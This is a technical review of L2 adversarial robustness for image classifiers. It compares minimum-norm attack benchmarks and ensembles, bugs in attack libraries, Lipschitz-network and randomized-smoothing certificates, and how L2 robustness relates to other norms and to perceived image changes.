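Fixed-radius attacks need a search over radii. For L2, AttackBench starts at a radius of 1 and doubles it after a failure or halves it after a success. Once it has one radius that works and one that doesn't, it bisects between them. The ten trials share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 100 gradient steps.

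### The leading L2 attacks

On CIFAR-10, DDN and Auto-PGD tie for first with 92.9%, followed by targeted Auto-PGD with 92.2%, PDGD with 91.7% and FMN with 90.8%. The tie is surprising because Auto-PGD was designed for a fixed radius. Auto-PGD's original code also took about two and a half times as long to run as DDN. On ImageNet, DDN again comes first.

The averages do not show the large differences between models. The table gives the L2 scores of four attacks on each CIFAR-10 network, with Auto-PGD and FAB run from their original code.

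| Network | DDN | Auto-PGD | ALMA | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.9 | 96.8 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 98.0 | 96.6 | 62.5 | 96.8 |
| k-winners-take-all | 83.2 | 92.8 | 37.6 | 1.4 |
| Wang's adversarially trained network | 96.6 | 96.0 | 98.4 | 93.6 |
| Average | 92.9 | 92.9 | 76.0 | 74.5 |

ALMA beats DDN on the undefended network and on Wang's, the most conventional robust model of the five, but does badly on two of the others. FAB works well on four networks but finds almost no adversarial examples on the k-winners-take-all network, whose gradients are unreliable. An evaluator with an ordinary adversarially trained model should therefore pay more attention to the scores on Wang's network than to the average.

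Nearly all of the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so that its length doesn't determine the length of the step. Few use momentum or the Adam optimiser, and none uses a fixed step size. This is compatible with Croce and Hein's finding that step size hardly matters on L2-trained models, because their attacks only had to find some misclassified point in a ball. A minimum-norm attack has to converge to the nearest one, and a search with long steps keeps overshooting it.

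### The same attack in different code

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in performance than two different attacks do. On ImageNet under L2, Auto-PGD scores 95.9% in the AdvLib library and 36.2% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses the ratio loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy. The loss is probably not the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-10 the original code, still using cross-entropy, does better than AdvLib's version on four of the five networks.

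In ART, another widely used library, Auto-PGD averages about 71% on CIFAR-10 under L2, more than 20 points below the original implementation. ART's version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it uses up its passes before trying the smaller radii. The basic iterative method, a simple attack related to PGD, averages 88% in the Foolbox library and 23% in ART.

Small details of the code also matter. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack use two backward passes instead of one because they compute the gradients of two logits separately rather than the gradient of their difference. AdvLib's DDN scores 82.4% on the confidence-calibrated network, while a variant labelled "NQ" scores 98.0%. "NQ" presumably stands for "no quantisation", meaning the variant skips DDN's rounding to whole brightness steps.

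Cinà and colleagues also describe outright coding errors:

- The original code for a boundary-following attack by Brendel's group crashes unless every image in the batch starts out misclassified.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks fails on a batch if an image has a label equal to the number of classes.
- FMN in Foolbox can crash when it limits the number of changed pixels (the L0 norm).

TorchAttacks' L2 version of Auto-PGD failed without crashing, which is harder to notice. On the undefended network, it made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, and its 5.2% success rate is that network's error rate on clean images. A user who didn't check would have concluded that an undefended model was almost perfectly robust. By the definition above, this attack should also score 0%, but the benchmark's detailed results list 66.2%, so the scores of failed attacks need some caution. This problem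 shouldn't affect the leading attacks, which succeeded on nearly every image.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise users to audit an implementation before relying on it. They keep the ranking up to date on a public leaderboard. Adding a new attack requires running only that attack, because the benchmark stores the best distance for every image.

### Choosing an ensemble under a query limit

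No attack in AttackBench reaches 100%, so a combination should do better than any single attack. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues turned the area score into a method for building such combinations. They call the best curve the attack frontier and count forward and backward passes together as queries.

The pool contains the minimum-norm attacks listed earlier, each in several variants: an ordinary run, up to five random restarts, and targeted runs at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries, allocated in steps of 100. The method repeatedly makes whichever addition raises the average score most per query, until it reaches the limit.

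Suppose one attack would add 2 points for 200 queries and another 3 points for 600. The first adds twice as much per query, so the method selects it first. The method then recalculates the second attack's gain, which shrinks if the first attack has already found the same perturbations.

Scionis and colleagues built ensembles for limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, with each ensemble extending the previous one. The largest L2 ensemble allocates 6,100 queries to PDGD, 3,000 to ALMA and 2,900 to the minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. They tested the allocations on 13 models not used to choose the allocations, with 1,000 images per model.

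At the standard radius, the L2 ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models at every query limit. With 12,000 queries, they lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points on average. The table shows these results in more detail and adds the four models in the study that were trained only against L2 attacks.

| Models | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, CIFAR-10 (8 models) | 58.85% | 58.38% | 58.15% |
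| Held-out, ImageNet (5 models) | 17.96% | 16.14% | 15.08% |
| L2-trained, CIFAR-10 (4 models) | 73.53% | 73.60% | 73.55% |

Most of the gain comes from three ImageNet models, whose robust accuracy fell by 3.9 to 4.8 points. Twelve of the held-out models had been trained against L-infinity attacks, one against L0 attacks, and none against L2 attacks. On the four L2-trained models, the ensemble and AutoAttack differ by at most one image in 1,000, even though Scionis and colleagues used those models to choose the allocation. AutoAttack's figures for ordinary L2-trained models therefore look sound, but its L2 attacks seem weaker on models trained against other attacks.

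AutoAttack and the smallest ensemble require comparable amounts of computation. AutoAttack drops an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, so it uses between 372 and 7,006 queries per image across the held-out models, averaging about 4,300. The smallest ensemble uses 4,000 and returns a whole curve, whereas AutoAttack returns one point. On the ImageNet models, however, AutoAttack used fewer than 3,300 queries, so part of the ensembles' advantage there may come from extra computation.

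The nested design also saves work when someone compares a new defence with an established one. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below the old one's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can stop, because further queries cannot raise the new curve. Scionis and colleagues call this comparison conclusive. It settles how the two defences compare at 12,000 queries, but a stronger attack might still lower the old defence's curve.

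### Ranking defences by area

For defences, Scionis and colleagues reverse the construction. For each image, they take the minimum distance that the ensemble found for each model and keep the largest. These distances define the defence frontier, the curve of a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. A defence's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier.

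If the distances of models A and B are listed in the same image order, the frontier's distances are 0.3, 0.55, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8, with a mean of 0.89. A scores 0.56/0.89, or 63%, and B scores 0.78/0.89, or 88%. The denominator is the same for every model, so the index ranks models by their mean minimum distance, one of the two common measures that Carlini and colleagues listed in 2019.

To see how much the choice of radius matters, Scionis and colleagues ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten radii. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five ranks. A network that Jiang's group trained against L1 attacks ranks 14th at radius 0.5, with a robust accuracy of 62.2% under the largest ensemble. But it ranks third by area, because its accuracy falls more slowly as the radius grows.

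The rank changes among the 17 defences are less alarming than they sound. Near radius zero, the models rank mostly by clean accuracy. At very large radii, few images survive the attack on any model, so a handful can decide a rank. The study also mixes models trained for different norms, whose curves are more likely to cross. The four L2-trained models keep the same order under both methods, except for two that swap places, and those two differ by a single image at radius 0.5.

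### One radius or the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues want to replace single-radius leaderboards with curves that show robustness across all radii. Liang and colleagues had raised a related objection in 2023, that the usual justification for a radius, an unchanged true label, would support other radii equally well. The distances between CIFAR-10 images support this objection, since they give no reason to prefer a radius of 0.5.

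However, fixing the radius in advance prevents researchers from choosing one that makes their defence look good. Croce and colleagues also evaluate models under the conditions they were trained for, and criticise the earlier benchmark DEEPSEC for ignoring those conditions and using excessively large perturbations. They want to show which training ideas work, and for that a common test matters more than a complete description of robustness. A fixed radius can also match a defence's specific claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence's designers claim robustness to L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, a larger perturbation doesn't refute the claim.

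Ranking by area doesn't avoid the choice of radius either, because it gives every radius equal weight, including those at which the true label may have changed. Model B ranks first by area, although two of its five images can be misclassified with a perturbation of 0.2 or less, so it would be a poor choice for a user worried about barely visible changes. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show at which radii a model is robust, and advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters to them.

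Robust accuracy at radius 0.5 is a reasonable headline figure for L2-trained models, and there is little evidence that it ranks them incorrectly. It is much less adequate for comparing models with different training goals. Publishing the minimum adversarial distance for each image would support both kinds of comparison, because readers could calculate robust accuracy at any radius.

### What the best curve leaves out

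Both benchmarks measure attacks against the best attacks in their own pool. A score of 99% means that an attack came close to the shortest perturbations that any attack in the pool found, which may still be longer than the true minimum. If a better attack is added to the pool, the frontier drops and existing attacks can lose points without changing. The defence scores also depend on which models are compared.

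The pools also contain only gradient-based attacks, so a defence that masks its gradients could appear robust without lowering any attack's score. Scionis and colleagues say that their method doesn't faithfully evaluate such defences. AutoAttack has some protection because it includes the gradient-free Square Attack, and it prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. On the k-winners-take-all network, the drop was more than ten points. Scionis and colleagues' ensembles have no equivalent check, but their method could include gradient-free attacks because it needs only a distance for each image.

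## Proving that no adversarial example exists in the ball

A failed attack proves nothing, whereas a certificate is a proof that the ball around an image contains no adversarial example. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. For any one classifier,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy,

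where attacked accuracy is the share of images that withstand an attack. Take the earlier classifier, for which an attack left 360 of 1,000 images unbroken. If a proof covers 250 of them, true robust accuracy lies between 25% and 36%. The other 110 images remain undecided until a better attack breaks them or a better proof covers them.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier can have a large certificate for an image it confidently misclassifies, so certified accuracy counts only correct predictions.

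### What exact verification can handle

Many image networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. If every unit's state (on or off) is fixed, the network is linear and the nearest misclassified point is easy to find. An exact verifier has to rule out adversarial examples for every combination of states that can occur in the ball, and 50 units that can each be on or off allow 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. Solvers discard most of these in bulk, but the time needed still grows quickly with the size of the network.

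*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) puts the practical limit of exact verification at about 100,000 activations, and only for networks trained in a way that restricts what they can learn. Most verifiers are therefore conservative. They replace the set of values each layer can produce with a larger, simpler set, and they either certify the image or return no result, which can happen even when the ball contains no adversarial example.

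Two other approaches work on much larger networks. One is to build the network so that its logits cannot change quickly as the input changes, and the other is to average its predictions over random noise added to the input.

### A certificate from the margin

Write F(x) for the vector of all the logits, and suppose that

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

for every x and δ. The number L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. Let m be the correct logit minus the highest wrong one. A wrong class can overtake the correct class only if this gap closes. The shortest way to close it is to lower the correct logit by m/2 and raise the wrong one by m/2, which moves the logit vector by √(m²/4 + m²/4) = m/√2. A perturbation moves the vector by at most L‖δ‖₂, so the prediction cannot change as long as

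‖δ‖₂ < m/(√2·L).

With m = 1 and L = 1, the certified radius is about 0.71. At the same L, certifying a radius of 0.5 takes a margin of 0.71, and a radius of 1 takes 1.41. Once L is known, certifying an input takes only one forward pass. Multiplying all the logits by 10 doesn't change the certified radius, because m and L both grow tenfold.

In the linear example worked by hand, the logits are s(x) and a constant 0, the margin is 1.0 and L is 5. The formula gives 1/(5√2), or 0.14, which is less than the true distance of 0.2 because the formula allows for a rise in class B's logit, which is constant here. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead use the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two logits. That constant is also 5 in this example, and dividing the margin by it gives exactly 0.2.

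A large margin is little evidence of robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image.

### Keeping the constant at 1

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof that the Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. This product is easy to compute but often far larger than the chain's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1.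 With ten such alternating layers, the bound is 1,024 and the true constant is still 1.

If every layer has a constant of 1, the product is 1 too. But a layer that halves all distances also satisfies this limit, and ten of them would shrink the margin about a thousandfold. Designers therefore prefer layers that preserve distances. A matrix W with WᵀW = I, called orthogonal, does so exactly, because ‖Wv‖₂² = vᵀWᵀWv = ‖v‖₂² for every vector v. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train such matrices:

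- A penalty in the training loss pulls each matrix toward WᵀW = I. The result is only approximately orthogonal.
- A formula converts an unconstrained matrix into an orthogonal one, and training adjusts the unconstrained matrix. The Cayley transform, for example, takes any matrix B with Bᵀ = −B and computes (I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹. If B is a 2-by-2 matrix with off-diagonal entries −2 and 2, the result is a rotation by 90 degrees.
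- The optimiser starts from an orthogonal matrix and takes only steps that keep it orthogonal.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) keeps a network's weight matrices close to orthogonal during training. Each update multiplies a weight matrix by a matrix exponential that is itself orthogonal. Because the updates are small, the first few terms of the exponential's series are accurate enough. After each pass through the data, the optimiser resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

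Image networks also need to combine neighbouring pixels, usually through convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, perhaps with a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. Each block rotates the channels, shifts a quarter of them by one position in four directions, and rotates them back. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

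The activation function must not shrink distances either. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it maps all negative values to zero. LipNeXt applies the absolute value, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, to three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

Training must also produce large margins, or the certified radii will be valid but close to zero. One common loss subtracts √2·ε, the margin needed to certify radius ε, from the correct logit before computing the cross-entropy. The image then counts as correctly classified only if the correct logit is still the largest.

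### How much LipNeXt certifies

The usual radii for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier ones, including AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025).

| Model and parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
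| BRONet, 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

When both are trained with generated images, the largest LipNeXt has more than seven times as many parameters as BRONet and scores 5.5 points higher in clean accuracy, but only 1.3 points higher in certified accuracy at radius 108/255. Generated images make a larger difference at that radius, adding 12 points to BRONet's certified accuracy. Without them, the larger LipNeXt overfits and has lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at the two larger radii. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which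 doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reaches a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255, with a clean accuracy of 57.0%. BRONet's certified accuracy is 37.6%, or 40.7% when it is trained with generated images, which LipNeXt did not use. At radius 1, a separately trained LipNeXt reaches 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet. This LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 41.0%, which is low for ImageNet, so most of the images that count against it at radius 1 are ones it misclassifies even when they are unaltered.

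These certificates are proved for exact arithmetic, and a software implementation can invalidate them. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler's group found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, a Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than such a certificate allows. The power method, a common way to compute a matrix's Lipschitz constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L and therefore too large a radius. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, so its guarantees also depend on how closely the stored matrices stay orthogonal.

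### CLEVER estimates a radius without proving it

Ordinary networks have no known small Lipschitz constant, so Weng and colleagues estimate a local one, the steepest slope of a logit difference inside a ball around the image. They sample gradients at random points in the ball and use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the largest gradients in the sample to the largest in the whole ball. Their CLEVER score is the logit difference divided by this estimate.

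CLEVER runs on any network, including large ImageNet models, and its scores broadly agreed with the distances that strong attacks found. But its samples can miss the steepest region. If the logit difference is 1 and the slope is 2 at nearly every point but 10 in one small area, sampling will probably suggest a radius of 0.5, although the maximum slope guarantees only 0.1. Random noise can miss adversarial examples for the same reason. Because a CLEVER score can be too high, an attack can refute it by finding a shorter adversarial perturbation, which is impossible with a valid certificate.

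### Randomized smoothing

The noise-based approach treats the network as a black box. Cohen and colleagues start with any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that f is most likely to give the noisy image. If that class has a probability p above one half, g returns the same class everywhere within an L2 distance of

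σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16.

The proof looks for the least favourable base classifier:

1. Fix a perturbation δ. At x, the base classifier gives class A with probability p. At x + δ the cloud of noisy images has moved by δ, and the question is how far A's probability can fall.
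2. The images that become more likely after the move are those that lie furthest in the direction of δ. The probability of A falls most if f gives a different class to exactly those images.
3. The worst f is therefore linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For A to have probability p at x, the boundary must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away.
4. After the move, A's probability under this worst f is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

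In the numerical example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower A's probability from 99% to 91% at worst, and one of length 1 can lower it to 63%. At length 1.16, A's probability can fall to 50%, and another class may become as probable as A.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that, with two classes, no larger radius can be certified from p alone, because the base classifier could be the worst-case linear classifier with the same p. If the base classifier is linear, the certified radius equals the distance to its boundary. For example, at σ = 0.5, a point 0.2 from the boundary has p = Φ(0.4) = 0.655, so its certified radius is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With more than two classes, knowing the runner-up's probability p_B can give a larger radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

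The noise is much longer than the perturbations it protects against. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 is typically 0.5·√3,072, or about 28, long. This difference in length reflects the earlier finding that random perturbations must be roughly √d times as long as worst-case ones to do the same damage. The certificate applies only to g, not to the base classifier.

### Sampling, failure probability and the ceiling

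Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the guess.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the guess comes up.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p that is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

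The fresh samples are needed because reusing the first ones would overestimate p for a class that won the first count partly by luck. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is about 0.989, and at σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.145 instead of the 1.16 that p = 0.99 would give.

The estimate also limits the radius that can be certified, however robust g is. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the bound on p is only α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, that is 0.99993, which gives a maximum radius of about 3.8σ, or about 0.95 at σ = 0.25. With 10,000 samples, the maximum drops to 3.2σ.

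For each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning too large a radius. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable for security-critical uses, and say that a lower failure probability would require many more samples. The formula suggests that lowering α has only a small effect on the radius. With the same 100,000 samples, going from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the ceiling on the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy is not very sensitive to α.

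Their objection to the amount of computation is stronger. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates more than 1,500 GPU-hours for all 50,000 validation images, so researchers usually certify between 100 and 1,000. Predicting without a certificate takes 0.15 seconds per image with 100 noisy copies, but g then abstains on 12% of ImageNet images. An attacker can also cause abstentions, even inside the certified radius, by pushing the vote close to a tie.

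### Denoisers and the best smoothing results

A larger σ raises the possible radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues, who trained their base classifiers on noisy images, got their best result at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25 and at radius 3 with σ = 1. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) eases this trade-off by letting σ vary between images. The proof still holds as long as σ is constant within each certified region.

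In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) did not change the classifier. They added the noise, applied a pretrained diffusion model once to estimate the clean image, and passed the estimate to a standard classifier. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. Diffusion models normally remove noise over many steps, but a single step was faster and more accurate, probably because each extra step adds a little new noise and detail that was not in the original image.

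A denoised image can still differ from the classifier's training images. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that makes the denoised image hardest to classify, and train the classifier on the resulting images. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
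|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row uses only 100 images, so the 74% has a standard error of more than four points. But Hedayatnia and colleagues used only 10,000 samples per image, which lowers the result at radius 3. For an image to pass at that radius with σ = 1, at most 3 of its 10,000 noisy copies may get a different label, whereas about 100 could if there were 100,000 copies.

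On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certify 79.3% of the full test set at radius 0.25 and 65.5% at radius 0.5, after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues use a smaller classifier and certify 54.6% of 500 test images at radius 0.75 and 46.6% at radius 1.

Smoothing certifies clearly more images than Lipschitz networks at the larger radii. On CIFAR-10, it certifies 65.5% of images at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing certifies 64% and LipNeXt 22.4%. Some of this lead comes from pretraining on other data, which LipNeXt did not have. However, LipNeXt gives a deterministic guarantee and needs only one forward pass.

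### Why these proofs suit the L2 norm

Both approaches depend on the geometry of L2. An orthogonal matrix preserves a vector's L2 norm but can change its L-infinity norm, the size of its largest coordinate. For example, rotating (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0, √2), which increases the L-infinity norm by a factor of √2. In d dimensions, the factor can be as large as √d. Gaussian noise is equally likely in every direction, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the perturbations certified by smoothing with it, from the class probabilities alone, form exactly an L2 ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) mentions both attempts to certify other shapes and a series of negative results about smoothing.

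According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the best L-infinity guarantees from smoothing come from converting L2 guarantees. The L2 ball must then contain the whole L-infinity cube, whose corners at the usual L-infinity radii are 1.74 from the center on CIFAR-10 and 6.09 on ImageNet. With 100,000 samples and the usual failure probability, certifying a radius of 6.09 requires noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

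### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

Papers on Lipschitz classifiers report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radii below 0.5, which makes their results look closer to attacked accuracies at 0.5 than they are. At radius 0.5, ViT-L/2 has an attacked accuracy of 86.06%, about 21 points above the best smoothed classifier's certified accuracy of 65.5%. At the smaller radius of 108/255, ViT-L/2's attacked accuracy is at least 86.06%, so LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% is at least 30 points lower.

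Neither gap gives lower and upper bounds on a single model's true robustness, because each compares two different classifiers. At radius zero, where there is nothing to prove, ViT-L/2 is already 5.8 points more accurate than the smoothed classifier and 4.3 points more accurate than LipNeXt. Computing a Lipschitz certificate for ViT-L/2 is not straightforward, because its attention layers, which update each part of the image with a weighted mix of information from the others, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing ViT-L/2 would give a certificate, but only for the smoothed version.

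On ImageNet at radius 3, Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 29% accuracy for a smoothed classifier, while Engstrom's adversarially trained model from 2019 has 28.3% accuracy under attack. The certified accuracy matches the other model's attacked accuracy mainly because the smoothed classifier uses much newer and larger networks.

Weak proofs probably account for a large part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. A Lipschitz certificate assumes that the margin falls at the fastest permitted rate until it reaches the boundary, and smoothing assumes the worst base classifier consistent with p. Real networks are rarely as bad as either assumption. Both certificates also cover points outside the valid pixel range, which an attacker cannot use. Weak attacks probably account for much less of the gap, since stronger attack ensembles have barely changed AutoAttack's results on L2-trained models, although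 that evidence comes only from attacks. Attacking and certifying the same classifier at the same radius would remove the difference between models and leave only the images that are neither successfully attacked nor certified.

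## What an L2 score says about robustness outside the ball

L2 attacks and certificates cover only a small ball around each test image. People who use a classifier usually worry about a wider range of changes, so it matters how well an L2 score predicts robustness to those changes.

### Other norms

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner advised anyone testing a defence to establish robustness in the L2 norm, reasoning that a defence that stops their L2 attack would also stop their other attacks. Their L2 attack does not limit the size of the perturbation, and a classifier with no adversarial example at any distance would be safe in every norm. But real classifiers are robust only up to a limited distance, and limited robustness in L2 does not guarantee robustness to attacks in other norms.

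Robustness in L2 guarantees some robustness in other norms. A perturbation's L2 norm is at most its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and at most √d times its L-infinity norm. A CIFAR-10 image that is robust at an L2 radius of 0.5 is therefore also robust at an L1 radius of 0.5 and an L-infinity radius of about 2.3/255. But the usual test radii are 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L-infinity, which are 24 and about 3.5 times as large.

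Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the same CIFAR-10 networks in all three norms, with 1,000 images for each. The table gives robust accuracy for seven of the networks.

| Network | Norm used in training | L1, radius 12 | L2, radius 0.5 | L-infinity, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | L2 | 26.2% | 70.3% | 29.6% |
| Rade | L2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| Rade | L-infinity | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
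| Gowal | L-infinity | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| Wang | L-infinity | 11.3% | 71.1% | 67.8% |
| Jiang | L1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Maini | all three | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

Engstrom's and Wang's networks have almost the same L2 score, but Wang's is more than twice as robust under L-infinity, and Engstrom's is more robust under L1. Neither result is predictable from the L2 scores alone.

Rade's two networks give the cleanest comparison because both use the ResNet-18 architecture. Training against L2 instead of L-infinity lowers L-infinity robustness by 13.5 points and raises L1 robustness by 37.8 points. The same pattern appears in Scionis and colleagues' ranking of 20 networks by the area under their curves. The four L2-trained networks rank second, fourth, fifth and sixth under L1, but 12th, 13th, 14th and 17th under L-infinity.

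The ten ImageNet networks in the study were all trained for L-infinity robustness. At an L-infinity radius of 4/255, their robust accuracy is between 27.7% and 53.9%. At an L2 radius of 3, it is between 1.4% and 34.3%, and half of the networks are below 7%.

Training on several norms at once makes robustness more even across them. Compared with Engstrom's L2 network, Maini's gains 15.1 points under L1 and 5.9 under L-infinity, but loses 11.4 under L2. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) write in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* that a network trained against several attacks is generally less robust to each one than a network trained against that attack alone. But Rade's L2 network beats Maini's in all three norms, so a better training recipe can matter more than the choice of norms. Against an attacker free to use any of the three, accuracy is at most 43.1% for Rade's network and 35.5% for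 Maini's.

Laidlaw and colleagues also attacked networks for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, in five ways: L2 perturbations, L-infinity perturbations, small spatial distortions, colour changes and changes to the image's JPEG encoding. An L2-trained network correctly classified 12.3% of images under all five attacks, compared with 0.5% for an L-infinity-trained network. L2 training seems to be the better of the two, but neither protects much against an attacker who can choose the method.

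### Perceptual distance

Researchers often justify an L2 limit by saying it keeps changes invisible. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks with pixel norms. Half of those 27 used the norms because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

A sideways shift of one pixel can move an image far outside the ball. If a 32-by-32 colour image is black on the left half and white on the right, shifting it one pixel to the right turns one column from white to black, which changes 32 × 3 = 96 values by 1. The L2 distance is √96, or about 9.8, almost 20 times the usual radius of 0.5. Even if the two halves differed in brightness by only 0.1, the distance would be 0.98, almost twice the radius.

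Classifiers are often vulnerable to rotations and shifts. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. They tried 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts on each image, and counted the image as an error if any combination changed the label. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Gradient-based search was much weaker than trying every combination, because the loss has many separate peaks as the angle and shift vary. Robustness to pixel changes gave no general protection against rotations and shifts, though the pixel-robust networks they tested were trained against L-infinity perturbations, not L2 ones.

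Sen and colleagues showed participants a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and had them press a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just see a difference. The study used ten perturbation patterns per photograph, and 42 of the 68 participants passed the attention checks. If people judged differences by L2 distance, all ten patterns for a photograph would become visible at the same L2 norm.

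The thresholds were very different. For the macaw, the median was an L2 distance of 4.1 for a perturbation made with PGD and 17.3 for a pattern that moved every value toward mid-grey by the same amount. Sen and colleagues give distances on the 0-to-255 scale, which are divided by 255 here. For the cat, they changed 288 red values, and the median was 4.1 when the changes were scattered at random and 2.5 when they were grouped around the eyes. Like L2, the other pixel norms didn't fit the results, and neither did several more elaborate measures, including one based on a neural network. The participants could go back to the original photograph at any time, which someone inspecting images in practice usually can't do, so real thresholds are probably higher.

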